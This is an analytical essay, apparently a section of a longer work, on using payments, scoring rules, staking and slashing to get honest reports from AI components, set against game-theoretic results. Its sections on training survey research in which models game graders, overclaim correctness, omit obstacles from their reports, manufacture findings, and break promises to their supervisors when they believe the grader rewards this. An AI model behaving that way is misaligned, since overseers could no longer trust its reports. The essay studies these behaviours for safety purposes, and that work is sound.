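Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several documents. With the ordinary reward, it got 63 per cent right, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.37. With the Brier score added to the reward, it got 62 per cent right and the gap was 0.03. Calibration also improved on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. Stangel and colleagues report the same kind of improvement on unfamiliar questions.

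In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, half the agents that could gain by exaggerating were still above the cutoff when the prompt described a Brier score. Training doesn't require describing the score in the prompt. It also requires correct answers only for the training questions, whereas scoring live claims would make the department wait months for outcomes. But the developer must keep other benefits out of the training signal. If the signal also rewards the analyst whenever the department uses its claim, training will teach the exaggeration that Boutilier's deduction is meant to prevent.

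### Rewards for finding planted faults

The calculations for planted errors showed that a checker could report "fail" every time and collect every reward. Rosu and Wang (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. They first rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were, then gave it a yes-or-no reward on models whose instructions contained a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

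It helped to have a judge compare two investigations of the same model instead of grading each one separately, and to leave planted behaviour out of half of the training cases. The trained auditor then scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The trained auditor also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Rosu and Wang found that the cases without planted behaviour were necessary to keep false alarms low. In the theory, the penalty for false alarms serves the same purpose.

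A good average score doesn't show that the training worked as intended. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four test environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as overclaiming that their answers were correct. In some cases the ordinary performance score stayed the same or rose as the shortcut became more common.

### A separate reward for confessing

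*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., OpenAI, 2025) separates the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. After the model gives its main answer, the researchers ask it for a confession, an account of whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge model rewards the confession only for its honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating on a test keeps the reward it got by cheating.

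This removes the conflict of interest that Boutilier's mayor has to pay to offset. In this training, a confession affects only its own reward, so there is no other benefit to deduct.

Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. On average across their tests, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaves, since a model that misbehaved in 10 per cent of cases and hid 44 per cent of those would also score 4.4 per cent. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest. The method also relies on the truth being the easiest way to satisfy the judge, which is less likely when the judge can't check what happened.

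A confession could help with omissions, which scoring rules can't address because there's no statement to score. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

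The finding doesn't show why a model leaves out obstacles. A grader that prefers work that looks complete could teach it this, but so could training that rewards short summaries. Either way, if the retriever can't open a folder and doesn't mention it, the department's analyst will treat the remaining documents as the whole file. Asking the retriever separately what it couldn't open gives it a place to report the problem. But if the department then sent less work to retrievers that admitted to obstacles, and a developer trained on the results, the training would again penalize admitting them.

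### Training towards an equilibrium

Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Debate to Equilibrium*, make a Bayesian Nash equilibrium the aim of training. In their method, ECON, several language models work on a problem, and the system combines their work into one answer. Each model chooses the response with the highest expected reward given its beliefs about what the others will do, so the models don't have to exchange messages. They prove that regret grows more slowly with ECON than with multi-agent methods that don't aim for an equilibrium. On six tests of reasoning and planning, ECON did 11.2 per cent better on average than existing ways of combining models.

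This shows that the idea of an equilibrium can be useful in designing a training method, but it isn't evidence that the trained models reach one. To test that, researchers would have to hold all but one of the models fixed, retrain that one for its own reward, and see how much it gains. Better answers can't replace this test, because a team can improve without reaching an equilibrium, or reach one that produces bad answers. ECON also trains its models for a shared task, while the department's components come from developers who don't train them together.

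### Traits the reward doesn't target

Training on a payment can change more than the behaviour that the payment describes. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each report $y$ by $e^{\eta A(y)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Let $z(y)$ be 1 if the report has some trait, such as a confident tone, and 0 if not. For small $\eta$, the share of reports with the trait changes by

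$$\Delta\bar z\approx\eta\,\text{Cov}(z,A).$$

A trait spreads if reports that have it tend to earn more, whatever the reason. If 30 per cent of the analyst's reports sound confident, and these earn 0.1 more on average than the rest, the covariance between confident tone and payment is $0.3\times0.7\times0.1=0.021$. With $\eta=1$, one update raises the share of confident reports by about 2 percentage points, even if the designer never meant to reward tone.

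Biologists know this relation as the Price equation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives it for language models and uses it to explain how training can amplify traits that the reward doesn't target. The equation's estimates closely followed the observed changes in models trained with GRPO.

One such trait is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and acting accordingly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

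An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that for each kind of task, a habit specific to that task starts out 1,000 times as likely as reasoning about the grader, and that both earn full marks. Each round of training multiplies the weight of each strategy that works on that round's task by $e^{0.1}$. If 100 rounds all use one kind of task, both strategies grow equally and the habit stays 1,000 times as likely. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten kinds, each habit gets ten rounds and grows by a factor of 2.7. Reasoning about the grader works on every kind, so it gets all 100 rounds, grows by a factor of 22,000, and ends up about eight times as likely as each habit.

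*Physics of RL* uses a more general toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant no matter how unlikely it is at the start. Both this model and the invented example assume that reasoning about the grader carries over from one kind of task to another.

Honest reporting could carry over as well. If every environment rewarded honesty, training across varied environments would favour honesty as much as it favours reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gains an advantage from environments where the grader rewards something else, such as passing a test by any means. Developers who want varied training to teach honesty therefore need graders that don't reward dishonesty, and checking every grader gets harder as they add environments.

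### Models that side with the grader

While the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and one that shares the developer's aims behave alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what the model believes about the grader. The method has three steps:

1. Write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe the grader as preferring one behaviour and another authority, such as the company's leadership, as preferring the opposite. Write a second set with the preferences swapped.
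2. Train one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same task. The more their behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

The documents describe only what each authority prefers, so the model can't just imitate other models' behaviour. Højmark and colleagues didn't put the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test. In one of their examples, a model chose the users' preferred style because it reasoned that graders would reward siding with users.

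They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Promise broken, grader said to reward completion | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
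| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided with the grader more on harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership. In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

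These results apply to the tasks in the study and to versions of o3 without safety training. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it.

A reward-seeking model doesn't necessarily cheat. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could write code just to pass the tests, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as the developer wanted, but its reason for doing so lasts only as long as it expects a grader to notice cheating.

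Such a model seems to suit the proofs, because it forms a belief about which actions are rewarded and acts on it, as they assume. In the formula from the previous section, it has a large $w$. But the reward it pursues may not be the department's payment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that pursue reward on the current training episode from others that pursue related targets, such as the return on a single action. A model that pursues only its training score has no direct reason to avoid a fine that the department charges its developer six months later. It may respond to the fine if it takes the department for a grader, but that would have to be tested for each model.

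### Honesty as a disposition

Training can also target honesty directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), OpenAI trained a model as usual but mixed in a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model became more truthful and transparent, including in fields that the trait training didn't cover, and was harder to steer towards harmful behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models* reports improvement on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker ones with other models. They suspect that their artificial training data was too poor for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

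The benchmarks alone can't establish that the model is honest by disposition. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may score well on alignment tests because it works out what the test rewards. The resistance to steering is better evidence because it shows the behaviour survives some pressure. Højmark and colleagues' method could test this more directly, by training the model on documents that describe a grader as rewarding dishonesty.

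If the department could choose between a reward-seeking checker and one that is honest by disposition, the choice would depend on how well it can pay. The two versions of o3 give a rough illustration, although neither is a pure case. The late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and 13 per cent when it believed the opposite. The early version kept it 76 and 60 per cent of the time. If the payment favours honesty in a share $s$ of cases, and the model knows which cases these are, the late version is more honest when

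$$0.91s+0.13(1-s)>0.76s+0.60(1-s),$$

or when $s$ is above about 76 per cent. The department can meet that standard for simple checks with planted errors. It's much less likely to meet it where a later stage gains from an exaggerated report, or where several components share a mistake that no planted error covers.

A checker that values honesty for its own sake would do better in those cases, and it needs no payment to be honest. But the proofs about validators don't cover such a checker. It is closest to the altruistic players of Reynouard and colleagues, whose good behaviour is assumed rather than proved. Evidence that a checker values honesty this way has to come from testing the particular AI model, and the department would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the weights.

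Planted errors are useful with either kind of checker. They give a reward-seeking checker its incentive while it is still in training. With a checker that is honest by disposition, they measure how often it misses errors and can reveal a change after an update. This measurement is less accurate if the checker recognises the planted errors, and a reward-seeking checker has a reason to try to recognise them.

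## Is the player the model or the organisation that runs it?

The software that runs an Ethereum validator computes which block to vote for and signs the vote whatever the reward, so it doesn't maximise anything. Kiln published its blocks late because people at the company chose to and changed the software. Chen and Golab's proof is about such people, who own or manage a stake and decide whether the machine stays on.

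The same reading is possible for a pipeline. Suppose the purchasing department pays the developer of the checker, who can supply either of two models. The careful one costs $c_1=20$ cents per claim and catches a share $d_1=0.9$ of planted errors. The quick one costs $c_2=2$ cents and catches $d_2=0.5$. With a share $f$ of planted errors, a reward $B$ for each catch and a penalty $P$ for each miss, the developer does better to supply the careful model if

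$$f(d_1-d_2)(B+P)\ge c_1-c_2.$$

If one claim in 20 has a planted error, the reward and penalty must add up to at least \$9. Neither model has to be told about the payment or respond to it. The developer only has to compare what each model would earn.

Switching models also has a fixed cost, which might be \$5,000 for a developer. If $B+P$ is \$10, the careful model earns 2 cents more per claim, so the developer needs 250,000 claims to recover that cost. If $B+P$ is \$20, it needs about 23,000. A department that is one customer among thousands may have no influence on the developer of a general-purpose model, though it can still buy from someone else.

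The validator proofs assume that players seek profit and can spend money, and a firm fits both assumptions much better than a model does. The other two assumptions are no easier for a firm to meet, because firms don't necessarily share a prior and one firm might supply both the analyst and the checker.

### Choosing agents as a game

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, model the choice of agents as a game. Each stakeholder $i$ picks an agent $a_i$, which includes the model, its prompt, its tools and its training. The payoff $u_i(a)$ is the value the stakeholder expects from the interaction of all the chosen agents, minus the cost of its own agent. In equilibrium, no stakeholder can gain by switching its agent while the others keep theirs.

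The stakeholders are rational and risk-neutral by assumption, but the agents can behave in any way. If an agent miscalculates or ignores a payoff, $u_i$ already includes the effect. The equilibrium therefore makes sense even if no model maximises anything, provided the stakeholders know roughly what each combination of agents would earn them.

In one invented example, two firms use agents to negotiate a contract. Each firm chooses a strong or a cheap model, and Firm 2 also decides whether to give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. Each cell shows Firm 1's payoff, then Firm 2's.

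| | Firm 1: strong | Firm 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 2: strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Firm 2: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Firm 2: strong with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Firm 2: cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Firm 1 earns more with the cheap model whatever Firm 2 chooses, and Firm 2 earns most with the cheap model and the tool whichever model Firm 1 chooses. Each therefore earns 3.90, although both would earn more with strong models and no tool. If the platform that hosts the negotiation bans the tool, both firms choose cheap models and their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but Firm 2 earns 0.05 less.

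A platform can also change what firms choose by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two firms must pick a message format for their agents. They earn 5 and 3 if both pick ordinary language, 3 and 5 if both pick a structured format, and −2 each if they differ. The platform promises a bonus of 8 to any firm that picks ordinary language when the other doesn't. Ordinary language is then a dominant strategy for both firms, so both pick it and neither collects the bonus. The bribe in Buterin's P + epsilon attack works the same way.

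Madmon and Tennenholtz also build a game from data on 13 language models that bargained with one another. In its only equilibrium, both sides choose older Claude models. Vouchers for adopting recommended pairs of models would raise the total payoff by 29.6 per cent, at a cost of about 10 per cent of the original total. These payoffs measure success in bargaining, not honesty. To use the approach for honest reports, the department would have to measure how each available model affects its developer's earnings, and measure again whenever a model changed.

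### Misleading one's own agent

An operator may do better by giving its agent a goal that differs from its own. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who each tell a learning agent what they value. The agents then play a game repeatedly, each trying to minimise its regret under the values it was given, but the users' payoffs depend on their true values. Kolumbus and Nisan call the game manipulation-free if it is a Nash equilibrium for all users to tell their agents the truth.

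*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that the second-price auction can be manipulated. In its example, converted here to cents, two advertisers use agents to bid in a long series of auctions for identical advertising slots. A slot is worth 40 cents to the first advertiser and 50 cents to the second, who tells its agent this true value.

| The first advertiser tells its agent | Outcome | Average price | First advertiser's gain per auction |
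|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | Loses | – | 0 |
| 100 cents | Wins almost every time | About 27 cents | About 13 cents |

If the second agent bid its full 50 cents, the first advertiser would lose 10 cents on every slot it won. But agents learn from what their bids earn. Once the first agent always bids more than 50 cents, the second earns nothing whether it bids 10 cents or 50. It has no reason to settle on 50, so its bids stay spread across the range from 0 to 50 cents, and the price falls.

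In any single auction, with the rival's bid already fixed, 40 cents is still the first advertiser's best bid. Exaggerating helps the advertiser because it changes what the rival's agent learns over many auctions. In first-price auctions, users do best by telling their agents the truth. The losing agent's bids then keep the winner from bidding much lower, and the price ends up close to the second-highest value.

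Kolumbus and Nisan prove the result on spread-out bids for two agents that use multiplicative weights and have fixed values. They expect a smaller loss of revenue in real advertising auctions, which have many bidders and changing values. A long initial period of random bidding can also lead agents to bid truthfully.

Firms that mislead their own agents can all end up worse off. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 1/2 per unit, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If both tell their agents the true cost, each earns 1/36. If only one firm claims a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent produces less, and the firm's profit rises to 1/32. But when both firms can do this, the equilibrium is for both to claim 2/5, and each earns only 1/50.

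Even a player with a dominant strategy may gain by misleading its agent. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in a two-player game when the player would earn more by committing to a different action first and letting the other respond, provided it can misstate its values freely enough. The gain depends on the other agent's response, so it disappears if honest reporting is strictly best for every component, whatever the others do. Payments that depend only on planted errors can meet this condition, but peer prediction can't, because a checker's best report depends on what its peer reports. Under peer prediction, a developer might train its checker on rewards that differ from the department's payments in order to influence what the peer learns, but this can work only if the peer is still learning from the payments.

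The auction is even less reliable when the agents can pay one another. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that such payments make the second-price auction unstable for any regret-minimising agents if the two highest values differ. Payments between bidders can keep the losing bids so low that the auctioneer earns nothing.

### Staking on audits of reasoning

Several projects have copied staking and slashing to get reliable judgements about AI outputs. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network that checks the step-by-step reasoning of language models. It splits the reasoning into segments and sends each to several auditor "seats". Ordinary programs check arithmetic, language models check facts and coherence, and people handle difficult judgements. Auditors submit sealed votes before revealing them, so that nobody can copy. A human auditor earns $R$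 for a right vote and risks losing $P$ for a wrong one, with a probability that rises as the auditor's reputation falls.

Under the main theorem's stated conditions on votes and payments, audits rarely fail, honest auditors almost certainly profit over time, and malicious ones almost certainly lose money. In the paper's example, $R$ is 6, $P$ is 8, the probability of slashing is at most one-half, and honest people are wrong 30 per cent of the time. An honest auditor then earns at least 3 per segment on average.

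The results on profit cover only the human seats, because the incentive analysis treats programs and language models as "always correct". The analysis of votes, however, gives language models an error rate of 5 per cent, and in the experiments single language models were right only 52 to 68 per cent of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an operator who fills a language-model seat with a cheaper, worse model, which is the most obvious way to cheat.

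For human auditors, the theorem compares honesty only with always voting wrong, so it doesn't cover an auditor who approves everything. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70 to 85 per cent of segments are correct, which is enough to calculate what such an auditor would earn at the highest slashing probability.

| Auditor | Votes that are right | Average earnings per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Checks honestly | 70% | 3.0 |
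| Approves everything, 70% of segments correct | 70% | 3.0 |
| Approves everything, 85% of segments correct | 85% | 4.5 |
| Always votes wrong | 0% | −4.0 |

An auditor who approves everything also saves the effort of checking. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this can be profitable until the auditor's reputation collapses, and suggest planting known errors. But reputation follows the share of right votes, so an auditor who is right 85 per cent of the time by approving everything would end up with a higher reputation than an honest one. Planted errors would have to make up about 18 per cent of segments to make the two reputations equal. The theorem shows that honest auditing can be profitable, but it doesn't show that it is an auditor's best choice.

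*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of the framework, counts a vote as correct for payment if it agrees with the consensus, so it has the weaknesses of paying for agreement. Its analysis still assumes that auditors' errors are independent and that language models are never malicious, though the paper does discuss shared mistakes and recommends using models from different families.

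### Staking on audits of skills

SIGIL comes closer to treating the operator as the player. It audits "skills", packages of instructions and tools that AI agents load to carry out tasks. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how at least five auditors deposit tokens and vote on whether a skill is safe. Each auditor may use a language model, run the skill in isolation or choose any other method, but is paid the same whichever it picks and bears the cost of a poor choice.

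Reputation runs from 0 to 1,000 and determines the weight of a vote. If $R$ is the base reward and $r$ an auditor's reputation, a vote that agrees with the consensus earns $rR/1000$, before a protocol fee, and a vote against it costs $2R$. An auditor therefore breaks even, before the cost of the work, by agreeing with the consensus in a share of cases equal to

$$\frac{2}{2+r/1000}.$$

A newcomer starts with a reputation of 100 and must agree with the consensus 95 per cent of the time. An auditor with full reputation needs only 67 per cent. This discourages anyone from creating many false identities, but it also makes an honest newcomer lose money if its model agrees 90 per cent of the time.

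Shen and colleagues state that honest auditing is the unique Nash equilibrium, even when developers can offer bribes, but they assume that honest auditors always hold most of the reputation. The immediate payments alone couldn't produce this result, because if all five auditors vote "safe" without looking, each earns a reward, and anyone who switches to "unsafe" loses $2R$.

Later re-audits are supposed to correct such mistakes. If a re-audit overturns an approval, each auditor who voted "safe" loses $2R$, and those who dissented share 40 per cent of the money. Suppose one auditor finds a hidden flaw that the other four have missed, and a re-audit will reveal it with probability $q$. Leaving aside later changes in reputation and any reward for supplying evidence, the auditor expects

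- $-2R+3.2qR$ from voting "unsafe"
- $rR/1000-2qR$ from voting "safe"

An auditor with full reputation gains from honesty only if $q$ is above about 58 per cent, while the threshold for a newcomer is about 40 per cent. An auditor with a better model than everyone else's may therefore gain more by voting as if its model were worse.

In tests with 1,079 real skills, the audit committee was right 97.6 per cent of the time. A separate part of SIGIL uses cryptography to check that the skill an agent loads is exactly the one the auditors approved. That guarantee doesn't depend on incentives, but it doesn't catch skills the auditors approved by mistake.

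### Validators that run language models

GenLayer is a blockchain network designed to settle questions that ordinary software can't, such as what a contract clause means. According to GenLayer's *Validators and Validator Roles*, validators deposit tokens, vote on proposed outcomes and earn rewards. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* explains that each validator runs an AI model such as GPT, LLaMA or Claude. A randomly chosen leader proposes a result, and a group of validators decides whether it is acceptable under GenLayer's "Equivalence Principle", which allows answers to differ in wording. A founding member told DL News that the network rewards accurate decisions and penalises incorrect ones, and that the team was still testing its slashing rules.

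These accounts describe a design and don't prove that honest operation is an equilibrium. If "accurate" means accepted by the other validators, as the procedure suggests, an operator earns most by running a model that agrees with theirs. The safest choice is the model most of them already use. Even if every operator follows the rules, a panel of many validators could end up giving close to a single opinion.

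*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes treating AI agents as business entities whose own stake can be slashed. Slashing doesn't improve an agent with fixed weights, but it could still help by selection, since an agent that has lost its deposit can no longer take part. Selection doesn't require anyone to maximise a payoff, but it works only after enough mistakes have been detected, and only if the operator can't bring the same model back under a new name.

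### The limits of operator liability

An operator can respond to a fine only if it can find out what its model does wrong. If a checker misreports one claim in 100, a developer that tests it on 300 claims with known answers has a 5 per cent chance of finding no errors. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass any number of tests. *Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants*, a post on the Ethereum Research forum, asks whether incentive analysis should allow for participants who are sometimes confidently wrong. It points out that the usual equilibrium argument weakens when such mistakes are common.

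A fine can still be useful when an operator doesn't know about a fault, because it gives the operator a reason to look for one. But if the department imposes a fine for every fault that becomes known, a developer that finds a fault has a reason not to report it.

Slashing requires evidence that a machine or an outsider can verify. On Ethereum, two conflicting votes signed with the same key are enough. A few faults in a pipeline can also be verified, such as quoting a sentence that isn't in the file or missing a planted error. Running the work again, as in Proof of Sampling, can also expose an operator that secretly uses a cheaper model. But a signed report that a certificate is valid doesn't prove that its author misread the file. TRUST and SIGIL settle such cases by other auditors' votes, so they may punish an auditor who is right when the others are wrong.

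A deposit also limits how much an operator can lose. Suppose a wrong verdict could cost the department \$200,000, the developer's deposit is \$10,000, and a better checker would cut the annual risk of such a verdict from 2 to 1 per cent. The improvement is worth \$2,000 a year to the department but only \$100 to the developer. A larger deposit narrows the gap but ties up more money, which may keep small developers out. In SIGIL, the fine depends on the base reward, which grows with the length of the skill, so an auditor risks little money on a short malicious skill, however much harm it could do.

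Finally, the department gets only the quality it can measure. In the example with two models, suppose $B+P$ is \$10 and the developer studies past tests until its careful checker catches 99 per cent of planted errors instead of 90. The developer then earns another 4.5 cents per claim, even if the checker finds no more genuine errors. A checker with fixed weights can't adapt to the department's tests by itself, but a developer that wants to earn more can retrain it.
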